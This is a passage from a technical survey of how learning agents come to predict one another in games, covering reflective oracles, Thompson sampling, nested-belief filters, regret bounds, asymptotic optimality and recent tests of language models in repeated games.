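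They never try because each believes that any departure from its routine will probably lead to a reward of 0 forever. If player 2 is patient and gives this punishment a probability above ⅔, departing is worth less than ⅓ to it, even if it would win every round if the punishment never came. Player 2 therefore sticks to its routine. The punishment hypothesis makes correct predictions as long as nobody departs, so data never count against it. The pessimistic gambler stayed away from the slot machines for the same reason. Both priors contain a grain of truth, but play doesn't converge to an equilibrium.

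Thompson sampling avoids the trap by adding randomness. An agent that uses it repeats three steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis about the environment at random, using its current probabilities as the odds.
2. Follow the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while.
3. Update on what it has seen, and draw again.

The agent follows each strategy until only a small fraction of the discounted future remains. This fraction has to shrink towards zero, so the runs get longer.

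Suppose player 2 gives the punishment hypothesis a probability of 90%. It then draws a different hypothesis about one time in ten, and eventually one of these draws leads it to play tails. No punishment follows, which refutes the punishment hypothesis, so player 2 can start to learn what its opponent does.

Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over the oracle's set of environments, then in any computable game and for any epsilon, the probability that a player's strategy is within epsilon of a best response approaches 1. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the details. The game doesn't have to repeat, and the players need no prior knowledge of it or of one another. The players must share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues add that the prior weights must sum to 1, because otherwise the draw in step 1 might never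 finish.

Like Bayesian players in a known game, these players may still respond badly to moves that nobody makes, because they can't learn about parts of the game they never reach. Leike and colleagues show that players with an oracle can avoid this if they know both the game and one another's strategies.

The guarantee is also less useful for an agent that can make irreversible mistakes, because it compares the agent's strategy with the best one available from the agent's current position. If the punishment is real, player 2 will probably trigger it while exploring and then earn nothing forever, a loss that the Bayesian player's caution would have prevented. No other strategy could earn more from that point on, so player 2 is then playing a best response.

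### A human and a robot learning together

The same theorem applies to a human and a robot that want to maximise the same reward, which only the human can see. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions that includes the true one, and uses Thompson sampling to maximise expected reward. If the human's behaviour also becomes optimal in the long run, and some program with access to the oracle could reproduce it, then both end up close to a best response. But the robot's response is based on its beliefs about the reward, which may be wrong.

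For example, a robot that thinks its owner is 60% likely to prefer tea makes tea every day. If the owner prefers coffee but can't communicate this, the owner can't do any better, and the robot is acting optimally given its beliefs. But the robot could raise the true reward by making coffee, so the two are not in equilibrium.

To close this gap, the argument assumes teachability, meaning that if the robot keeps misjudging the value of any strategy by more than epsilon, the human keeps losing more than epsilon by not correcting it. A human who acts optimally will therefore teach the robot, and the robot's errors will shrink until the response it believes is best actually is.

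The result depends mainly on this assumption. It requires that the human can convey the information, that the robot will change its behaviour in response, and that both happen soon enough to be worth the human's effort. It must hold even for strategies that the robot never uses. Even then, the human and the robot may reach an equilibrium that is worse for both of them than another one.

### Limit-computable answers

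No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm builds a table of answers in stages. At stage k, the table gives the probability of answering yes to each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The algorithm checks the table by running the programs in those queries for k steps each, then tries to extend it to the next query. If no extension passes the check, it goes back and changes earlier entries. It returns to each stage only finitely many times, so the entries converge to the answers of a reflective oracle.

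Someone can stop the program at any time and use the current table, but they can't tell how accurate it is. A simpler example is guessing whether a program will ever finish. We can run it and answer "no" until it finishes, then switch to "yes". The guess eventually becomes right for every program and stays right, but nobody can tell whether a "no" is final. By contrast, a program that computes π to ten decimal places can stop once it has them.

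A reflective oracle can't have that kind of accuracy guarantee. If a program could calculate the oracle's odds to within ⅓, it could do so for a query about itself and then deterministically do the opposite, which would bring back the original contradiction. Querying the oracle doesn't cause this contradiction because the program receives only a random yes or no, not the odds.

The tables also grow quickly. At stage 10 there are about 10³⁰ possible ones, although the search doesn't have to visit them all.

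The approximation could also leave agents without a common oracle. Two agents that run the same search to the same stage have the same table. If one stops earlier, its table may contain answers that the other has since revised, and the two could play strategies from different equilibria. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use one oracle, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Copies of the same software seem easier, since a designer can give them all the same table. An agent doesn't need to share its oracle with opponents that are ordinary programs, because the set already contains them.

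### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents discussed so far form beliefs about everything except their own choices. Wyeth and colleagues also apply their oracle to Self-AIXI, a proposed agent that predicts its later actions instead of planning them. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's own strategy was in the set of strategies it considered possible, but didn't construct a set that met this requirement. The oracle's set does, and in this case it is natural for the agent to use the same oracle for both itself and its environment.

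Meulemans and colleagues base a theory of multi-agent learning on self-prediction. Their embedded Bayesian agents hold beliefs about universes that include both the agent and its surroundings. An agent's own action is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what similar agents will do.

In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent plays against a near copy of itself and believes the copy will make the same choice with probability c. The agent expects 3c if it cooperates and 5 − 4c if it defects, so it cooperates when c is above 5/7, or about 71%. At c = 0.9, it expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

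Cooperation here can't be a Nash equilibrium, because defecting raises the agent's payoff from 3 to 5 if the copy's choice stays fixed at cooperation. An embedded agent instead changes its prediction of the copy's choice whenever it considers a different action. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. Under causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their effects, the agent should defect because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice.

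Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are linked to those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to the actual links. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents whose priors contain a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, but need further conditions to reach an embedded equilibrium.

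The difference matters because the agents may never get data that tests their beliefs about these links. Two copies that always defect never find out what the other would have done if one of them had cooperated. If they start out believing that c is only 0.3 after cooperation, they expect 0.9 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they may keep defecting even if the true value of c after cooperation is 1.

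The belief in similarity can come from the prior. Meulemans and colleagues use a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes only about 1,000 plus a short instruction to repeat the description. They prove that under this prior, an agent's strategy always carries some information about its environment.

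To obtain a grain of truth, they replace the reflective oracle with the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They conclude that their agents have "infinite-order theory of mind". This is true in the same sense that a two-entry table contains an infinite hierarchy. The agents' predictions of one another are consistent at every order, but no agent works through the orders one by one. The agents are also idealised, since no computer can calculate a Solomonoff prior exactly. The claim therefore describes what mutual prediction could look like and doesn't establish that any working system reasons this way.

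### Beliefs that everyone can calculate

Agents that share enough information can use ordinary computation to avoid nesting. One approach is to keep a public belief, a probability distribution over the state of the world and everyone's private information, calculated only from what all the agents have seen in common. They all calculate the same public belief, and each combines it with its own private information when it acts.

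Suppose that demand is equally likely to be high or low, and that two firms each receive a private signal that is right 80% of the time. It is common knowledge that firm 1 expands only if its signal is high. Firm 1 expands, and everyone sees it. The public probability of high demand is now 0.8. Firm 2 becomes 94% sure of high demand if its own signal is high, and 50% sure if its signal is low. Firm 1 can calculate both figures and assigns them probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32. Firm 2 and any outsider can calculate all of this too, so beliefs at every higher order follow from the same few numbers.

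The calculation works only if the firms agree on the starting probabilities, the accuracy of the signals, the public record and, above all, the rule that firm 1 follows. If firm 1 would have expanded regardless of its signal, but firm 2 treats the expansion as evidence of a good signal, firm 2 will be overconfident.

Planning with public beliefs is harder than updating them. What an action reveals depends on what the agent would have done with other private information, so at each step the planner has to choose a rule that assigns an action to every possible private signal, instead of a single action. With two actions, there are 1,024 rules for ten possible signals and about 10³⁹⁹ for the 1,326 possible two-card poker hands. Public beliefs also help less when little is public. In the email game, every message is private, so the public belief never changes, and the generals' choices depend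 entirely on their private message counts.

### A compact filter for nested beliefs

Another approach tracks private histories directly. In 2008, Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling, in *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs*, described a filter, meaning a procedure that updates beliefs as observations arrive, for agents that know one another's policies. It keeps a list of the ways events might have unfolded and a list of what each agent might have seen and done. It also stores two sets of probabilities:

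- how likely each course of events is, given what a particular agent has seen and done;
- how likely an agent is to have made particular observations, given a course of events.

These are enough to calculate any agent's beliefs at any order, so the filter calculates only the orders that an agent's policy uses. It works like a finite type space that changes over time.

The lists would grow exponentially if the filter kept everything, so it shortens them in three ways that don't affect the beliefs. It drops cases that everyone knows are impossible. It merges histories that lead an agent to the same beliefs. For example, ten growls, each from the left or right, can form 1,024 sequences, but only the number from each side matters, which leaves 11 cases. And it starts over when the agents have the same beliefs about the current state and those beliefs are common knowledge.

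Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested it on a tiger game in which one agent hears the growls and can send signals, while the other can only receive them and open doors. With all three simplifications, each update was exact and took a fraction of a second, no matter how long the game had lasted. Without them, update time grew exponentially.

The filter also handled the muddy children puzzle, in which each child can see the others' foreheads but not its own and must work out whether it is muddy. The children know that at least one of them is muddy, and each raises its hand once it is confident that it is. A lone muddy child sees only clean faces and raises its hand at once. If no hand goes up, at least two children must be muddy, and so on. Each additional muddy child requires another step of reasoning about the others. The filter reproduced this pattern with up to ten children, in a few seconds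 per step, without anyone having to choose a depth.

In a harder test, where two robots push boxes around a grid, the exact filter became impractical after five steps. Zettlemoyer and colleagues then limited the number of possibilities by discarding the least likely ones. Keeping 100 gave good estimates of the robots' beliefs about the world in an acceptable time, while keeping fewer was faster but less accurate.

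The filter requires more common knowledge than an interactive POMDP does. The agents must all know the same model of the world and exactly how each agent turns beliefs into actions. The filter doesn't choose those policies, so it suits a team with one designer much better than agents that meet as strangers.

Discarding unlikely possibilities is also a cutoff, by probability instead of depth, and it can change the answer in the same way. In the email game with ε = 0.01, the probability that the enemy is weak and the first email goes missing is only 0.005. If the generals removed this case from their model, general 1 would be certain that its first email had arrived. Attacking whenever the enemy was weak would then be an equilibrium of the simplified model, although in the full model neither general ever attacks.

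## What is an asymptotic guarantee worth in finite time?

A proof that an agent will eventually predict well is of little use to an agent that plays 10,000 rounds, unless good prediction begins before round 10,000. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem and the reflective-oracle results don't give a round by which it begins. Other results give numbers, but these measure different things.

| Guarantee | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
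|---|---|---|
| Limit without a rate | The error approaches zero | How large the error is at any given time |
| Bound on total error | All errors, over any length of time, add up to at most a known number | When the errors occur |
| Regret rate | After T rounds, average payoff is within a known distance of what the best fixed action would have earned | Whether more flexible behaviour would have earned more |
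| Error bound for a truncation | Keeping k levels, or the last k observations, costs at most a known amount | How much computation a large enough k takes |

Merging of opinions belongs in the first row, and the bᵏD bound for belief depth belongs in the last.

### A budget for prediction errors

If a Bayesian agent's prior gives the true process a positive weight w, its total prediction error has a limit. The agent forecasts with a mixture of all its hypotheses, so the mixture gives any sequence of data at least w times its true probability. The ratio of the true probability to the mixture's is therefore at most 1/w, a fact that Wyeth and colleagues use in their convergence proofs. Taking logarithms gives

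ln(true probability of the data / mixture's probability of the data) ≤ ln(1/w)

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its observations, each given the ones before it, so the left side is a sum with one term per round. Averaged over the true process, each term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truth and that round's forecast. The expected divergences therefore add up to at most ln(1/w), however many rounds there are.

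If w is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the total is at most 13.9 nats. A forecast of 71% for an event whose true probability is 50% has an error of 0.1 nats. The expected error can therefore be 0.1 nats or more in at most 138 rounds.

But those rounds can come at any time. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two opponents, one that always cooperates and one that cooperates until round 1,000,000 and then defects. If it faces the second, its forecasts are perfect for 999,999 rounds, but those rounds give no evidence about which opponent it faces, because both would have cooperated. In round 1,000,000 it gives defection a probability of ½, an error of ln 2, which uses up the whole budget at once.

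The bound on total error also grows with the complexity of the opponent's true program. Under a prior that gives an n-bit program weight 2⁻ⁿ, a 1,000-bit opponent allows 693 nats of error. An agent could have an error of 0.1 nats in each of 5,000 rounds against this opponent without exceeding the bound. Leike and Hutter (2015) note a similar limit for predicting deterministic sequences in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. If the shortest program for a sequence has more bits than the predictor has rounds, the bound on the number of mistakes rules nothing out.

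### Good forecasts and bad actions

The mixture bound applies only to data the agent receives. AIXI, an idealised agent Hutter proposed in 2000, maximises expected reward under a prior over every computable environment. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but generally not of actions it never takes.

They show how much damage this can do by constructing a "dogmatic" prior, the source of the punishment hypothesis that trapped the two matching-pennies players. This prior combines an ordinary universal prior with an environment that gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from a chosen routine, which can be any computable one. While the agent follows the routine, this environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts, so the data never count against it.

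Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the punishing environment has about 99% of the weight. The agent then expects less than 0.01 from departing from the routine, so it follows the routine as long as it expects more than 0.01 from that. This prior adds only ln 200, or 5.3 nats, to the bound on prediction error, but the agent may lose nearly all the reward it could have earned. In one task described in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, AIXI with a dogmatic prior predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, so it would do better by guessing.

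Nobody would deliberately choose such a prior, but it is hard to say which priors are safe because researchers have no agreed definition of a natural one. For prediction, changing the computer language that defines program length changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that no comparable guarantee holds for AIXI's payoffs. They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Pareto optimality therefore can't distinguish good agents from bad ones here.

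### Asymptotic optimality

Reinforcement learning has a separate guarantee for actions, called asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as the best possible policy could do from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use a strong version, in which the gap in value goes to zero, and a weak version, in which only the average gap over time has to.

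Suppose one slot machine pays out two-thirds of the time and another pays out one-third of the time. An agent that picks the worse machine only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 such choices in its first million rounds. The share of bad choices goes to zero, so the agent is weakly optimal, but the bad choices never stop, so it isn't strongly optimal.

A finite stretch of bad behaviour doesn't affect whether an agent meets either version. An agent could act at random for its first billion rounds, then switch to a method that learns properly, and still qualify as strongly optimal. It would qualify even if those rounds had ruined its prospects, as with the Thompson sampling guarantee.

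According to Meulemans and colleagues, researchers once conjectured that AIXI was strongly asymptotically optimal. The dogmatic prior is a counterexample, and the usual remedy is to add exploration. Simple methods of exploring are not enough in general environments. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t in round t, and some feature of its environment is visible only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over its entire future, the agent will explore in an average of only one of those rounds, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Thompson sampling avoids this problem, as do methods that explore whenever the agent expects to learn enough by doing so.

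### The price of trying everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that this much exploration is dangerous. They assume that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, including the agent's own destruction, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability one either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it.

An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment can never permanently stop testing an option. Suppose it gave up on some course of action in a situation that keeps recurring. Some computable environment fits all of its data so far but would reward that course of action with the maximum payoff forever, and the agent would not be optimal there because it would miss this reward. It therefore has to keep trying everything, including actions that might destroy it. If each attempt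 at such an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 99% chance of being destroyed within 459 attempts.

An agent avoids destroying itself only if its opportunities to do so run out. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because almost any capable agent in the real world could find a way to destroy itself.

Many proofs in reinforcement learning assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which makes every mistake reversible. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption may have misled researchers about how to explore safely. But their own theorem is also asymptotic and gives no rate, so it doesn't establish that an agent would come to harm within a realistic lifetime. It supports rejecting asymptotic optimality as a design goal better than it predicts what any particular agent will do.

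They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring. This standard is more modest, and it also sets no time by which the agent must meet it. However, the agent never has to test a dangerous action that its mentor would avoid.

### Learning without beliefs about beliefs

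No-regret learning gives explicit rates without representing an opponent's beliefs. An agent's regret after T rounds is the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the agent's actual total payoff. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret per round goes to zero whatever the opponents do.

One such algorithm is multiplicative weights. Let each action's loss in a round lie between 0 and 1. The agent starts with a weight of 1 on each of its N actions and repeats two steps:

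1. It picks an action at random, in proportion to the weights.
2. It works out what every action would have lost in that round and multiplies each action's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number.

The total weight starts at N. If the best action's total loss is L*, the final total is at least e^(−ηL*). In each round, the total also shrinks at least as fast as a factor of e^(−η × expected loss + η²/8). Combining these facts over T rounds gives

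expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The ln N term plays the same role as ln(1/w) in the mixture bound, with w = 1/N for each action. Choosing η to minimize the right side gives a bound of √(T ln N / 2).

With two actions, expected regret is at most 5.9 after 100 rounds (0.059 per round) and 59 after 10,000 rounds (0.0059 per round). A guarantee of 0.01 per round requires 3,466 rounds, and each further tenfold reduction requires a hundred times as many.

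These figures don't require a grain of truth. In matching pennies, a Bayesian player with Nachbar's three-strategy prior could lose forever to an opponent that always played tails. Playing heads would have won every round, so a player using multiplicative weights would lose at most about six of the first hundred rounds on average. The same regret guarantee applies against an opponent that reasons a hundred levels deep.

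### What regret leaves out

If every player has little regret, their joint play comes close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. A correlated equilibrium is stricter because no player would gain on average by switching even after learning which action the distribution selected for it. Algorithms that limit the regret from every rule of the form "whenever you played A, play B instead" bring joint play close to a correlated equilibrium, and their total regret also grows in proportion to √T.

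Such equilibria can be far from what the players want. Two generals who know that the enemy is weak have no regret if they both stay home in every round, although attacking together would earn each 1. They would also have no regret if a shared coin toss decided whether they both attacked or both stayed home. A designer can use the rate to estimate how soon play will look like some equilibrium, but not which one.

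Regret also doesn't account for how opponents would have reacted to different behaviour. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can earn 3 per round by cooperating with a tit-for-tat player. But defection would have earned 5 if that player's moves had stayed the same, so the agent's regret is 2 per round. Since payoffs run from 0 to 5, multiplicative weights guarantees regret of at most 294 over 10,000 rounds. Each act of cooperation adds at least 1 to regret, so the agent cooperates in fewer than 3% of rounds on average and earns about 1 per round. The guarantee holds, but the agent loses most of what it could gain by modelling its opponent's response.

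The guarantee is more useful for matching pennies. After 10,000 rounds, the two players' average strategies form an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with an epsilon of about 0.012. Foster and Young's result left open how agents that accept small losses might reach such an equilibrium, and multiplicative weights is one way. The guarantee applies only to the averages, though, and the players' probabilities in individual rounds can keep cycling.

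### Language models that sample and respond

A recent theorem applies the older Bayesian approach to language models. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) observes that language models choose somewhat randomly instead of maximising expected payoff exactly, so his agents use Thompson sampling over their opponent's possible strategies. He proves that, with probability one, play eventually comes close to an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game, for any epsilon above zero.

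The main version of the result assumes the following:

- The players repeat a known game, see every action and update by Bayes' rule.
- Each agent has a finite list of opponent strategies that includes the one its opponent actually uses.
- Its beliefs eventually concentrate on strategies that are equivalent to the true one for the purpose of choosing a response.
- At least one player could announce its best action in advance and still earn what it could secure by keeping its choice hidden. This excludes matching pennies.
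- The agents carry out the plans they select.

Kang bounds the loss from sampling. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent loses at most, relative to a best response to its beliefs, the probability that two independent draws from those beliefs would differ. If the agent gives one hypothesis 90% and another 10%, the bound is 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02. But Kang doesn't show how quickly beliefs concentrate, so the theorem gives no estimate of how long an agent needs to get near the limit.

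The second assumption raises the grain of truth problem again. Each agent's opponent is another learner that samples from its own beliefs, so the list has to include that learning rule or one that behaves identically. The lists in Kang's simulations contain simple deterministic strategies, and it is hard to see how these could match an opponent that is still choosing at random among hypotheses.

Kang tested copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, against each other in five repeated games, with 20 runs of each. One version chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. Another predicted the opponent's next move and then responded. The third sampled an opponent strategy from a list and used simulations to choose a plan. The table shows how often play matched the target in rounds 190 to 200, as a range across the five games.

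| Target | Direct choice | Predict the next move | Sample a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| A cooperative path named in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| The same path, with unknown payoffs | 0–10% | 4–15%, but 0% in one game | 73–79% |

The first row is weak evidence for the theorem because the target is broad. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet it, and direct choice also scored 100% in four of the five games.

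The second row shows a real difference between planning ahead and predicting one move. But the prompt described the cooperative strategy and told the agents to expect it from their opponents, so Kang treats the experiment as a test of whether agents can carry out a plan once they have favourable beliefs. It doesn't show that they would find the plan themselves, or that two different systems would agree on one. The surrounding software also contributed by simulating the candidate plans. Scores from rounds 190 to 200 don't show how quickly the agents reached that level.

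### Keeping only recent history

Two other results from 2026 bound the error of agents with limited memory. In *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, Sang and Maheshwari (2026) study players who have both public and private information about a changing world. Because the full record of observations grows forever, Sang and Maheshwari build a smaller game in which players remember only the last ℓ public and private observations. They prove that any Nash equilibrium of the smaller game is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the original, with an epsilon that shrinks to zero as ℓ grows.

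In their worked example, the formula for epsilon simplifies to

10 × r × αˡ / (1 − δ)²

where r is the largest possible reward or loss in a round, δ is the discount factor and α measures how slowly old information loses its influence. For r = 1 and δ = 0.9, this is 1,000 × αˡ. Since no player's total payoff can change by more than 20, the bound is empty until αˡ falls below 0.02. The table shows the memory needed to bring epsilon down to 0.1, if each round adds one of four possible public observations.

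| α | Rounds of memory | Possible public records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 270 million |
| 0.7 | 26 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.9 | 88 | 10⁵³ |

The smaller game needs a separate state for each possible record, so a guarantee can be explicit and still be far beyond any computer.

The assumptions are also demanding. In the example, α is the influence of the current state on the next one, multiplied by the largest ratio between a signal's probabilities in different states. For a signal as accurate as the tiger game's growls, that ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. With that ratio, α is below 1 only if the current state shifts the next state's probabilities by less than about 18 percentage points. The tiger game doesn't meet this condition, because the tiger stays where it is until someone opens a door.

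Sang and Maheshwari also assume that what players infer from the public record doesn't depend on the strategies they use. This rules out many of the cases that make higher-order beliefs important. In the earlier example of public beliefs, firm 1's expansion revealed a good signal only because firm 2 knew the rule firm 1 was following.

*Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (Kim, 2026) derives an error for a single agent that shrinks in proportion to ρᴴ, where H is the memory length and ρ is below 1. This again requires the effect of old information to fade exponentially. The agent must remember its actions as well as its observations, because the same observations can imply different states depending on what it did.

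Kim's bound compares the cost calculated from full beliefs with the cost calculated from truncated ones while holding the actions fixed, so it doesn't measure how well a controller with limited memory would perform. His theorem even puts the best cost calculated with finite memory at or below the lowest achievable cost, which no real controller could beat. He tested the bound on a simulated object whose position was visible but whose speed was not, with memories of 0 to 100 steps. As memory grew, the error in beliefs fell roughly exponentially, and the error in calculated cost fell in proportion. But the controller acted on its full history throughout, so the test doesn't show how well it would have controlled the object with a short memory.

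### Forgetting events is different from truncating beliefs

Limiting memory removes old observations, while truncating a belief hierarchy removes beliefs about beliefs. A level-2 agent can still remember everything that has happened. Even if players in Sang and Maheshwari's smaller game remember only two rounds, their strategies are consistent at every order of belief because they solve for an equilibrium.

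The email game shows how different the effects can be. Suppose the generals know the rules and reason without limit, but each remembers only its last five messages. All messages look alike, so a general that has handled a hundred can't tell whether it has handled a hundred or only five. With ε = 0.01, general 1 is 99% sure when its memory is full that general 2's is too, and general 2 is certain when its memory is full that general 1's is. It is therefore an equilibrium for each general to attack if its memory is full and stay home otherwise. In this equilibrium, the generals attack together in 95% of the cases where the enemy is weak.

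A truncated general also attacks after enough messages, but only because it makes a false assumption about higher-order beliefs. The forgetful generals' beliefs are correct at every order, given what they remember.

In the original game, where the generals remember every message, these strategies are not an exact equilibrium, because General 1 would prefer to stay home after handling exactly five messages. That situation is so rare that staying home then would raise its average payoff by only 0.005, which makes the strategies an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with an epsilon of 0.005. General 1 earns about 0.47 on average from them, whereas in the exact equilibrium the generals never attack and earn nothing. A small epsilon limits what a player could gain by deviating alone, but the players' behaviour and payoffs can still differ greatly from those in any exact equilibrium.
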